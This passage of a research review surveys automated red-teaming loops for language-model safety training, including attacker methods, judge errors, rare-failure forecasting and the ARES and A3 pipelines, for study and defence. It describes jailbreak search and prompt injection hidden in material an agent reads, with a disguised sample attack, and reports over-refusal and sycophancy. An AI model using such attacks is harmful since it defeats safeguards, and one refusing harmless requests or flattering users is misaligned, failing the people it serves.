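- **PPO with novelty**, which adds a bonus for prompts unlike earlier ones, varied the details more but stayed in the same hazard category.
- **GFlowNet**, which tries to produce prompts in proportion to their scores, kept asking in different words where somebody lives.

The PPO and GFlowNet prompts scored as fairly diverse on a standard measure that compares numerical representations of their meaning, even though they covered few categories of harm.

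*Active Attacks* addresses this problem by changing the target during the search. The attacker collects prompts that produce harmful answers. At intervals, the target writes a refusal for each collected prompt and trains on these refusals, so the old attacks stop earning a reward. The pipeline then resets the attacker to its original weights, which keeps it from returning to earlier kinds of attack, and starts again. The final safety training uses the prompts from all rounds. The default is five rounds, after which diversity stopped increasing.

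Yun and colleagues trained target models on 1,024 prompts from each attacker, then attacked every trained model with every method. All the reinforcement-learning attackers had the same number of attempts during their search. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four target models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Target trained on prompts from | REINFORCE attacks | PPO with novelty attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
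|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 92% | 82% | 97% | 89% |
| REINFORCE | 0% | 17% | 37% | 55% |
| PPO with novelty | 13% | 0% | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 7% | 16% | 2% | 28% |
| Active Attacks | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Each trained model resisted nearly all attacks from the method that had supplied its training data. A developer who tested the REINFORCE-trained models only with REINFORCE would have found no successful attacks, even though another method succeeded against them more than half the time.

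The abstract of *Active Attacks*, as presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, but the two figures come from different attackers against differently trained models. For the smallest target model, the new method succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained with the new method. The 31.28% figure had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points over three runs. Since the new method's first round is an ordinary GFlowNet attack on the untrained target, its collection should already include many of the failures that GFlowNet finds. Its clearest advantage is in the last column, where it found failures that the other methods had left in place.

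The extra training added 1 hour 18 minutes (5.8%) to a run of about 22.5 hours, so the method seems well worth using for models of this size. But against the smallest target, it found attacks in only 6 of the safety classifier's 11 hazard categories. The target may have had no weaknesses in the other five, or the attacker may have failed to find them.

### When one model writes, judges and learns

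Those experiments used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to reward the attacker, to decide which attacks had succeeded in the final comparison, and to sort the prompts into the categories used to measure diversity. If it doesn't recognise some type of harm, prompts that cause that harm get no reward and so rarely enter the training data. If any of them succeed in the final test, the classifier counts the responses as safe, and the missing category doesn't lower the diversity score. Yun and colleagues repeated the search with another classifier and again found varied attacks, but they didn't report whether either classifier caught harms that the other had missed.

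The problem gets worse if the model under training also writes the attacks and judges its own answers. Suppose the model hasn't learned that two household products are dangerous to mix. As the attacker, it is unlikely to write a question about the mixture. If the question comes up anyway, the model gives a dangerous answer and, as the judge, marks that answer as safe. The next version of the model starts with the same gap in its training, and a person reading the log would find no disagreement to investigate.

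A second judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each judge misses 10% of failures. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of failures get past both. If the second judge is a copy of the first, they may miss almost the same 10%. Two models from different developers probably fall in between, since they may have learned from much of the same text.

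### Rare failures and single responses

A pipeline can test the right prompt with a good judge and still miss a failure, because language models usually generate answers with some randomness. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, a single test will miss the problem 99% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 299 independent answers. If 10,000 people each sent that prompt once, about 100 would receive a harmful answer.

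In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models through Efficient Diverse Response Sampling*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) argue that safety training often makes harmful answers less likely without removing them. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 prompts from each of four safety benchmarks. On all four, the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer rose as they sampled more answers. It also rose when they made the model's word choice more random.

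Testing each prompt only once also skews the mix of failures. If one prompt fails 50% of the time and another fails 1% of the time, a pipeline that samples one answer per prompt is 50 times as likely to collect the first. With ten answers each, the chances are 99.9% and 9.6%, so the first is about ten times as likely to be collected. With 100 answers, the ratio drops to 1.6. Repeated sampling therefore gives rare failures a larger share of the training set, but it requires generating and judging many more answers.

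Most of those extra answers are near-identical refusals. Hajra and colleagues reduce the waste by starting many short partial answers, dropping those that look repetitive or unpromising, and completing only the rest. Their method matched the success rate of large-scale independent sampling with 8–29% of the computation. It doesn't solve the problem of overlooked groups, because someone still has to supply the prompt.

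### Good answers that the judge calls failures

Over-collection often starts with the judge. Suppose the judge in the running example catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. The table shows what would happen if the developer tested all 100,000 prompts once.

| Kind of prompt | Real failures | Real failures flagged | Good answers flagged | Share of flags that are real failures |
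|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 900 | 810 | 1,782 | 31% |
| Role-play | 1,800 | 1,620 | 144 | 92% |
| Rarely used language | 500 | 450 | 10 | 98% |
| All | 3,200 | 2,880 | 1,936 | 60% |

The judge is equally accurate on all three kinds of prompt, but its flags are unreliable on ordinary questions. Good answers there outnumber failures by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 2% of the good answers produces more flags than catching 90% of the failures. Ordinary questions account for 28% of the real failures but 54% of the flagged prompts. If a pipeline trained on every flagged prompt, more than a third of its examples would correct answers that had nothing wrong with them.

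Here the loop's preference for role-play gives it cleaner data than a search of the whole pool would. The loop's 1,000 tests produce about 179 flags, of which 91% are real failures. This advantage shrinks as the model improves. If training lowers the role-play failure rate from 20% to 2%, fewer than half of the role-play flags will be real.

Sampling several answers per prompt also makes false alarms more common. If the judge's errors are independent, a prompt that the model always answers well has a 2% chance of being flagged after one answer and an 18% chance after ten. Repeated sampling to find rare failures therefore needs a more accurate judge, or a second check on what the first one flags. If a second judge with the same error rates and independent errors reviewed the flagged ordinary questions, the share of real failures among those that both judges flag would rise from 31% to about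 95%. The same judge asked twice would probably repeat many of its errors.

Training an attacker on the judge's scores can increase the number of false alarms, because a false alarm earns the same reward as a real failure. Some of the example prompts that Yun and colleagues list from their attacker look like false alarms. One asks for the treatment of choice for tetanus, and the target model recommended an antitoxin. Another asks how to reach a US senator by telephone, and the target pointed to the senator's official website. A third asks about the laws against attacking people in Spain. Llama Guard 2 assigned each a hazard category, but many developers would consider the answers acceptable. Training a model to refuse such questions could contribute to over-refusal.

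These examples also cast doubt on the count of 6 out of 11 hazard categories. The tetanus question is the paper's example for specialised advice, one of the six. A higher count may mean that the attacker found more kinds of failure, or only that it found more ways to get the judge to flag a prompt.

### Examples that stay difficult

Even correctly labelled examples can be over-collected. Dasgupta and Hsu describe a case where their method does worse than random sampling. The data form two clusters of equal size. In the first, 5% of the points have the minority label, and further splitting could separate them completely. In the second, the labels are an even mix that splitting cannot separate. The method draws ten times as often from the second cluster, even though only the first would benefit from more splitting.

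Something like this seems to happen with real data. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) reviews a 2021 experiment by Karamcheti and colleagues on answering questions about pictures, in which eight active learning methods failed to beat random selection. Karamcheti and colleagues attributed the failure to collective outliers, groups of examples that resemble one another but differ from the rest of the data. One such group might be questions whose answers the picture doesn't contain. A model remains uncertain about them after training, so an uncertainty rule keeps choosing more of them.

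Snijders and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When they removed the hard-to-learn examples from the pool, the uncertainty-based methods matched and even outperformed random selection. This suggests that the selection rules worked for most of the data and that a limited set of examples caused their earlier poor performance.

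A safety loop could over-collect requests where people disagree about the right answer, such as how much detail to give about a dangerous sport. If the judge's verdicts on these requests are close to random, some answers will fail in every round, whatever the model has learned. The loop will then keep selecting these requests and take longer to collect clearer failures.

Removing difficult examples is risky, however. Karamcheti and colleagues identified the outliers with data maps, which show how a model's confidence in the correct answer changes during training. This method needs the correct answers, which an active learner doesn't have for most of its pool. A serious failure that persists through several rounds of training would also look hard to learn, and discarding it would leave the weakness uncorrected. Before dropping a persistent failure, a developer would need a person to check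 whether the example is ambiguous or the model is still dangerous.

### Red teaming that broadened coverage

Data collected without searching for failures can have larger gaps than data from a red-teaming loop. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor for AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Before each step, the monitor decides whether to let the agent continue, ask a question or stop it. The researchers began with recordings of agents at work, but several types of violation rarely or never occurred in them, so they added 512 invented cases through red teaming.

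Of these cases, 328 targeted the kinds of situations where the current monitor had made mistakes, both false alarms and missed violations. The other 184 targeted categories with too few examples, regardless of how the monitor performed on them. Each case came with a harmless twin that was identical up to the decisive step and then differed in one detail, such as a permission or a recipient. The twins make it harder for a monitor to succeed by stopping every agent working on a sensitive task.

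The additions increased the share of some rare categories among the unsafe training examples: 7.9-fold for faulty reporting by the agent, 3.6-fold for losing track of the current state of a task, 3.2-fold for mishandling an incident, and 2.7-fold for unsafe influence from the agent's stored memory. When Gu and colleagues trained a monitor without the additions, it let more violations through and blocked more harmless work.

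This is good evidence that red teaming can widen coverage, but it doesn't show that following a model's failures is enough. More than a third of the new cases came from a deliberate search for gaps, and Gu and colleagues don't report how much each source contributed to the rare categories. The search also relied on an existing list of categories, so it could not detect gaps in types of violation missing from that list.

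Shared blind spots are also possible, because GPT-5.6 wrote the specifications for the new cases, turned them into full examples and reviewed the results. The evaluation offers some protection because it used five existing benchmarks that contained none of the invented cases, and it scored accuracy against the benchmarks' own labels. GPT-5.6 also labelled when harm occurred, but the monitors' rankings were almost identical on the two kinds of label. Even after the additions, the training data contained almost no examples of environmental harm or of agents following a defective policy.

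## Starting with few known failures, and running out of them

An adaptive loop can use only the results it already has, and at the start it has few. Researchers call this stage the cold start. In the running example, a seed set of 20 prompts drawn at random from the pool has a 52% chance of containing no failure, which would leave the developer with an empty failure profile. A seed set of 100 contains about three failures on average, but 61% of the time none of them is in the rarely used language.

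The few results a loop has can strongly affect what it tests next. *CART* starts by testing each of 12 risk categories once. After that it mostly chooses categories by Thompson sampling, a rule that draws a random number for each category and tests the category with the highest number. For a category with n tests and f failures, the number comes from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution. It tends to be high if many of the tests produced failures, and it varies widely if there were few tests.

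Suppose only one of the first 12 tests finds a failure. The loop then picks that category for its next test 43% of the time, and each of the other eleven about 5% of the time. If the model actually fails equally often in all 12 categories, the loop favours that one only by chance. It can recover, because each further pass makes the favoured category less likely to be picked, and the others can still be picked. The loop in the running example has no such rule.

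### Choosing examples before any labels exist

Two earlier results, from 2020 and 2022, tackle the cold start with what a model has learned from unlabelled data. Yuan, Lin and Boyd-Graber (2020), in *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling*, worked with BERT, an early language model with about 110 million parameters. When BERT trains on only a few labelled examples, its accuracy varies widely with its random starting values, so its confidence is a poor guide to what it should learn next. But BERT has already learned to predict words in ordinary text, and their method, ALPS, uses that skill:

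1. For each unlabelled sentence, ALPS picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and computes the surprisal of each, −log P(token | sentence). This gives a list of numbers, one per position, with zeros for the tokens it skipped.
2. It normalises these lists and sorts them into k clusters.
3. It picks the sentence nearest to each cluster's centre, and people label those k sentences.

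A plain remark about a favourite television show has low surprisal, while a sentence about "catholic psychedelic synth folk music" has high surprisal. Clustering keeps ALPS from using its whole budget on similar unusual sentences.

Yuan and colleagues tested ALPS on news articles, two sets of film reviews and medical abstracts, labeling 100 examples in each of ten rounds. On the news and the reviews, ALPS gave the highest accuracy in the early rounds. On the medical abstracts, it roughly tied with BADGE, a method that combines uncertainty and diversity, but took 24 minutes per round compared with BADGE's 70. Uncertainty sampling alone did worst there. The differences between methods shrank as labels accumulated.

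ALPS also did about as well when it chose all 1,000 sentences at once as when it chose them in ten rounds. It doesn't use earlier labels, so an unlucky first batch can't skew its later choices. Its weakness for safety data is that it selects unusual text, so it can miss dangerous requests that are plainly worded.

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue for starting with typical examples. Their theory divides the data into an easy region, which holds a share p of it, and a hard region. After m₁ examples from the easy region and m₂ from the hard one, the expected error is

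p E(m₁) + (1 − p) E(α m₂)

where E is a falling curve and α scales how much each hard example contributes. The next example should go wherever it lowers this sum most. With E(m) = e⁻ᵐ, p = 0.8 and α = 0.1, it pays to favour the easy region while the total is below about 4.7 examples and the hard region after that. These units are idealised, and Hacohen and colleagues leave open how to find the switching point for a real task.

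Their method, TypiClust, groups unlabelled pictures by learned features. It then selects one picture for labelling from each of the largest clusters that have no labels, choosing the picture with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours. With ten labelled pictures chosen this way, a learner that also used the unlabelled pictures reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. This was an improvement of 39.4% over ten pictures chosen at random. TypiClust did worse than other methods when many pictures could be labelled.

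The two papers explain the cold start differently. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a barely trained model misjudges its own uncertainty. If that is the only problem, better estimates should solve it. Hacohen and colleagues tried this by training a network on every label in CIFAR-10 and using its confidence to choose examples for a new network. Starting with the pictures the trained network was least confident about gave poor accuracy, even worse than using the barely trained model's estimates. So, at least for images, hard examples are the wrong ones to start with, even when they are identified accurately.

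Newer tests with large language models mostly show the same advantage, but it is short-lived. Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, trained simple classifiers on text representations from five large models and two smaller ones, across ten tasks. TypiClust chose the best seed sets up to about 250–300 examples. Core-Set, which picks examples far from those already chosen, was consistently worse than random selection. The gain from TypiClust was large for sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories and marginal for a yes-or-no task, and it generally disappeared within five to ten rounds.

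*A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) reports that the change of strategy comes earlier with better pretrained features, at least for images. *LAUD* (2025) starts the process with an off-the-shelf language model instead of a random seed set, which tends to be unbalanced. Selection may also add little when the model is already strong. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active with random selection for training modern language models on preferences between answers, and found that active selection had difficulty improving on random.

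None of these studies trained a model on safety failures, so they apply to safety loops only by analogy. A failure filter favours hard examples from the first round, which may suit harms that earlier safety training covered thoroughly. For a harm that is new to the model, starting with plain, common versions of the request and adding disguised ones later may work better.

### How the seed limits the search

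Safety loops rarely start with a random sample of expected use. They can start from a single example of a failure, as in A3. This suits a developer who already knows what the problem is, but variations on an example of flattery will probably reveal more flattery and little about how the model handles dangerous chemistry.

A public collection of attacks gives the search many starting points, but it can also limit what the checks cover. In ReSI, Zheng and colleagues drew both the attacks and the validation prompts from WildJailbreak. A kind of harm missing from that collection would also be missing from the training data and from the test used to decide whether a new version replaces the old one. They did evaluate the finished models on other attacks, which gives some protection against such gaps.

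A collection can also be narrow in ways its categories don't show. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) points out that programs for rewriting seed prompts have mostly been designed to cover more categories of harm and styles of attack, without accounting for who is asking. Its own method rewrites prompts using personas of expert red-teamers and ordinary users.

With a taxonomy, the loop starts from a list of possible failures, so it doesn't have to discover each one by luck before testing for it. CART first tests each category only once, which would miss a 20% failure rate four times out of five, so the loop relies on later tests. CART also has 4,090 seed cases from public and internal sources, and in its experiments every fourth test was scheduled to build on one. It records whether each prompt came from a seed or only from the taxonomy and earlier results, so a reviewer can check how far the search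 moved beyond its starting material. As in StepSafe, though, a taxonomy can't direct the search to kinds of failure it leaves out.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, directly compared seeds for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A strong seed attack succeeded in fewer attempts than a sweep through a taxonomy, but the sweep covered far more techniques. A weak seed did worse on both counts. The comparison could favour the sweep, because the taxonomy that guided it also defined the techniques they counted. However, they labelled every attack from its text alone and checked diversity with a measure that didn't use the taxonomy.

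They also cite results from another system, ASPIRE, in which a search that only followed up earlier successes had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that only explored had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. The exploring search seems better for producing training data, since it found three times as many weaknesses with a success rate only a few points lower, but a developer who judged seeds by attack success rate would choose the search that followed up earlier successes.

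### When the failures run out

Successful training removes the failures that guide the loop. If the model in the running example improves until it fails on one prompt in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests will find no failures about 90% of the time. Thompson sampling gives little direction when no category has any failures. The least-tested category then tends to get the highest draw, so the loop goes back to testing all categories about equally.

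In ReSI, an attack method needs a minimum number of successes before its data are used in the trial training runs. A method that still finds a few serious failures could therefore contribute no data. A round without failures may mean that the model has become safe or that the attacks have become outdated.

The number of random tests needed to find a failure of probability p follows from the calculation used earlier for repeated answers to one prompt. For a 95% chance of at least one failure in n independent tests, the chance that all of them pass must be 5%:

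(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. It also works in reverse, so if 30,000 random tests all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

| Failure probability | Random tests for a 95% chance of one failure | Expected failures in 100 million uses |
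|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1 |

The last column multiplies the failure probability by the number of uses, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does to estimate incidents after release. A developer could run 30,000 tests, see no failure, and still release a model that fails thousands of times.

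The rule assumes that the prompts are a random sample of expected use, which a loop's own tests are not, and that the judge is perfect. The judge in the earlier example wrongly flags 2% of good answers, so it would produce about 600 false alarms in 30,000 tests, and a person would have to find the roughly three real failures among them.

Some methods reach rare failures with less computation. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift the sampling budget towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the failure, while still estimating its probability. Searching over prompts is less dependable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that such a search often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest events, so their estimated probability falls to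 zero.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A pass-or-fail test hides how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure each prompt's elicitation probability p(x), the probability that one answer to prompt x shows the unwanted behaviour. From a small sample, they forecast how high this probability will be for the riskiest of n prompts:

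1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)), which rises with the risk.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The slope a is negative.
3. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S = 1/n gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and converting back gives the forecast probability exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

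The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the riskiest prompt's probability by the same factor.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest has a probability of one in 10,000. Between those two points, the base-10 logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4. Extending the line gives a probability of about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000 and 6.5% for the riskiest of a million. A developer who sampled one answer to each of the original 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no failures.

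Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. Some misses were large enough to bring the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

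Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, so extrapolating from thousands of prompts to billions remains untested.

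### Why adaptive selection breaks the forecast

The method assumes that the sampled prompts and the deployed ones come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ. Adaptive selection makes them differ by design. In the running example, role-play makes up 90% of the tests but only 9% of expected use. If the riskiest prompts are all role-play, a prompt that is one in 1,000 in the loop's data is only one in 10,000 in use. In the worked example, a developer who fitted the line to the loop's data would forecast 1.7% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts from users, but the true figure is 0.2%.

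The forecast can also be far too low if the sample lacks a rare but risky kind of prompt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) built a game in which a model must keep a password secret and only 0.32% of the prompts are especially strong attacks. A sample of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. When they also restricted the sample to the mildest kind of attack, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

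Even random sampling doesn't guarantee a good forecast. On real user prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Real prompts may be more varied than those in the substance tests, which a language model wrote from a standard instruction.

They propose fine-tuning the model until small samples do predict its worst failures. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. But training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

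A safety loop creates a similar problem when it trains on the riskiest prompts it has found. A forecast based on those prompts would cover only the model behaviour that training had just improved.

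## Whether failure-selected data train safer models

Developers train a model on the worst prompts a search has found in the hope that the model will improve on other prompts too. Researchers have tested this by training copies of one model on differently chosen data. Some results favour adaptive selection, but in most of these experiments the datasets also differed in size, variety or the general material mixed in, any of which can affect how safe the model becomes.

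### Adaptive and uniform search in ARES

The most direct evidence for adaptive search comes from ARES, a pipeline by Liang and colleagues. It simultaneously looks for faults in the language model and in the reward model that scores its answers during reinforcement learning. If the reward model gives harmful answers high scores, safety training reinforces those answers.

In ARES, a helper model composes each attack prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a forensics expert preparing a courtroom demonstration asks how to fake a video of someone speaking. The helper also writes one harmful and one safe answer to the prompt. The language model answers the prompt, and a judge scores its answer from 0 (safe) to 5. The reward model scores the helper's two answers. ARES keeps the case if either the language model or the reward model fails.

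For the first 500 rounds, ARES picks the parts of an attack uniformly at random. After that, a successful attack changes the weight w of each part it used to

w′ = min( w × [1 + 0.2 × s_judge/5 + 0.2 × min(s_rm/40, 1)], 0.15 )

where s_judge is the judge's score and s_rm is the reward model's. An answer that is as harmful as possible and also earns a high reward raises the weight by 40%, up to the cap of 0.15. The category to which the part belongs gains weight as well, and ARES then rescales all the weights so that they sum to one. Because the rule only multiplies and rescales, no weight ever reaches zero, and the search can return to parts that found nothing early on.

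The search ends after 4,000 failures or 15,000 attempts. ARES first retrains the reward model on the cases it scored wrongly, then uses the retrained reward model to train the language model on the prompts that led to harmful answers. Both steps also include general helpfulness examples and harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse.

Liang and colleagues tested the adaptive part by running the pipeline on Qwen3-1.7B with and without the changing weights. In the table, StrongREJECT is a benchmark of harmful requests, like HarmBench, and MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

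| Test | Uniform search | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe answers | 91% | 97% |
| HarmBench, safe answers | 88% | 95% |
| MMLU, correct answers | 56% | 56% |

The share of unsafe answers fell by more than half on both safety benchmarks, a large effect for changing only the search. The two training sets would be the same size if both searches reached 4,000 failures. The uniform search could reach that number within 15,000 attempts if at least 27% of its attacks succeeded.

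Both searches targeted failures, so the comparison shows that the choice of where to search matters, but not whether failures make better training examples than prompts the model handled well. It also omits the over-refusal rate for the uniform version. This rate matters because a model can score higher on these safety benchmarks just by refusing more, as another ARES experiment, described below, shows.

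ARES outperformed ordinary safety data with fewer examples, so size doesn't explain its advantage. With 2,000 of its own ARES cases, the model answered 91% of HarmBench safely, compared with 88% after the same two-step training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a general collection of 10,800 pairs of answers. With 4,000 ARES cases, it also did better on PKU-SafeRLHF's own benchmark, giving 96% safe answers against 82%. But the two datasets differ in far more than how their cases were found, since the ARES prompts are also more elaborately disguised.

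### A3 and the worst tenth of the prompts

A3, the automated agent of Zhang and colleagues, starts its search from a single failure. The target model describes what seems to have caused the failure, and this description becomes the first hypothesis, a category of queries that should produce the same failure. The agent receives the failure rates, wrongful refusal rates and sample queries for all the hypotheses so far. Each new hypothesis changes an earlier one in at most two ways, such as topic or structure. A separate program then writes 20 harmful queries for the new hypothesis, along with 20 harmless counterparts.

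Ten iterations with five or six hypotheses each give roughly 1,000 to 1,200 harmful queries. The agent divides the hypotheses into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for a held-out test. The training and validation queries come from the same set of hypotheses. The held-out ones are supposed to be clearly different, but the agent itself chooses them.

A second agent fine-tunes the target model on a mix of the new examples and general training data. The target model wrote the answers in the general data itself, so that its ordinary behaviour would change little. Across 30 trial runs, the agent adjusts the learning rate, the share of general data and the weight of each hypothesis based on earlier results. The goal is a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability, with as few wrongful refusals as possible.

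Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct with three problems:

- **Sycophancy**, in which the model drops a correct answer because the user disagrees. On held-out queries, the failure rate came down to 5.3%, with 1.1% wrongful corrections of users who were right. On an existing sycophancy benchmark, failures fell from 68.0% to 42.0%.
- **Political neutrality**, in which the model should present opposing views without taking a side. Its score on an existing benchmark rose from 45.7% to 70.4%.
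- **Nested jailbreaks**, which combine several simple jailbreaks in one query.

For the first two problems, Zhang and colleagues also reported two tests of general ability, and neither score fell by more than half a percentage point.

Their most informative comparison used the nested jailbreaks. They selected directly for failures by generating ten times as many prompts as they needed and keeping the 10% that provoked the worst responses from the target model. They then rewrote those responses to be safe and trained on the result. The trained model still failed on 19% of the validation queries and 12.7% of the held-out ones, far above the 5% goal. It also wrongly refused 8.3% of the harmless validation queries.

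So picking the worst prompts from a large batch is not enough. It is harder to tell how much A3's adaptive search contributed, because A3 differed from this baseline both in how it generated prompts and in how it weighted and mixed them. Zhang and colleagues give both differences as likely reasons for the gap. The result also doesn't show that keeping the worst tenth did harm, because they didn't train a comparison model on a random tenth of the same prompts.

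Two smaller comparisons change fewer things at once. The first replaced A3's data with an existing public set of sycophancy examples, keeping the mixing strategy and settings that had worked best for A3's data. Failure rates were higher, which suggests that the difference came from the data and not the mixing, though settings tuned for one dataset may suit another badly. The second involved no training. An agent chose 20 examples to put in the model's prompt, revising its choice after each evaluation, and often did better than 20 examples picked at random. This holds the number of examples fixed, but the agent chose whatever raised its score, which need not be the worst failures.

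### Older experiments with human question writers

The cleanest test of failure selection used question-answering data rather than safety data. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to three groups and had them write five questions about each short Wikipedia passage. One group earned a bonus for each question that BERT answered wrongly, the second earned a bonus for each that another model, ELECTRA, answered wrongly, and the third wrote questions with no model present.

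For each passage, the researchers put whichever of the five questions had fooled BERT into one training set. For a second set, they drew the same number at random from all the questions the BERT group had written about that passage, whether or not they had fooled the model. A third set contained the same number per passage from the group without a model. Each set had about 11,300 questions.

The table gives results for RoBERTa, a third model, trained on each set. It averages the published shares of exactly correct answers over three test sets that people wrote to defeat a model and over twelve other test sets.

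| Training questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 24.3% | 43.9% |
| Written to fool BERT, random draw | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| Written to fool BERT, successes only | 32.8% | 38.0% |

Training on questions written to fool a model greatly improved accuracy on adversarial tests and lowered it only slightly on other tests. Keeping only the questions that did fool the model brought no further gain on the adversarial tests and lowered accuracy on all twelve of the others. The training sets ranked the same way on those twelve tests, on average, for BERT and ELECTRA. All the models tested are large, flexible networks, so any regularising effect of the skewed selection was too small to make up for the loss.

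The filter changed what the questions were about. In samples of equal size, 148 questions written without a model began with "when", compared with 103 of those written to fool BERT and 50 of those that did fool it. BERT was probably good at dates, so a model trained on its failures saw few questions about them. The filter may also have selected the question writers' mistakes, as with the mislabelled film reviews.

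Adding ordinary data recovered some of the lost performance. When Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 existing questions to each set, RoBERTa's average on the twelve tests rose to 47.7% with the standard questions and 47.0% with the random adversarial ones. It reached 42.2% with only the successful adversarial ones.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few. Their writers produced sentences that did or did not follow from one of ten passages. Some worked without a model, some against a fixed model, and some against a model that was retrained after every round. Each method ran for 20 rounds of 550 sentences. For the final test, the researchers and other experts wrote about 1,000 sentences about the same passages without a model.

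In the first four rounds, the sentences written without a model gave the best results. By round 20 the order had reversed, and the model trained on data from the updated opponent made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data. The sentences written against the updated opponent were also more varied. At equal dataset size, they contained 25,600 distinct word pairs, compared with 23,300 in the standard data, and resembled one another less. Old tricks stop working on an updated opponent, so the writers have to find new ones. Yun and colleagues saw much the same with their automated attackers.

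The two studies tested different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Wallace and colleagues kept every sentence whose label passed a check, including those that had not fooled the model, so their data resemble the second row of the table, not the third. They also ended up with about 700 examples per passage, while Kaushik and colleagues had three or four. Their improvement was on new sentences about familiar passages. On two outside test sets, all the final models performed about equally well, and no better than the starting model.

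Together, the experiments favour searching for hard cases over many rounds and keeping more than just the cases where the model failed. Many safety pipelines search over many rounds but discard the cases that the model handled well. It is unknown whether this does as much harm in safety training as it did in question answering, since learning to refuse is very different from learning to answer a question about a date.

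### Over-refusal and forgetting over repeated rounds

Each round of safety training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests (over-refusal) or lose skills and defences it had (forgetting). Liang and colleagues measured both effects by removing parts of the ARES training mixture. The table shows wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training mixture | StrongREJECT, safe answers | Wrongful refusals | MMLU |
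|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 97% | 10% | 56% |
| Without general examples | 96% | 14% | 51% |
| Without examples against over-refusal | 99% | 19% | 54% |

Removing the training examples that discourage over-refusal nearly doubled wrongful refusals but also raised the safety score. A loop that measured progress only with attacks would have rated that model higher.

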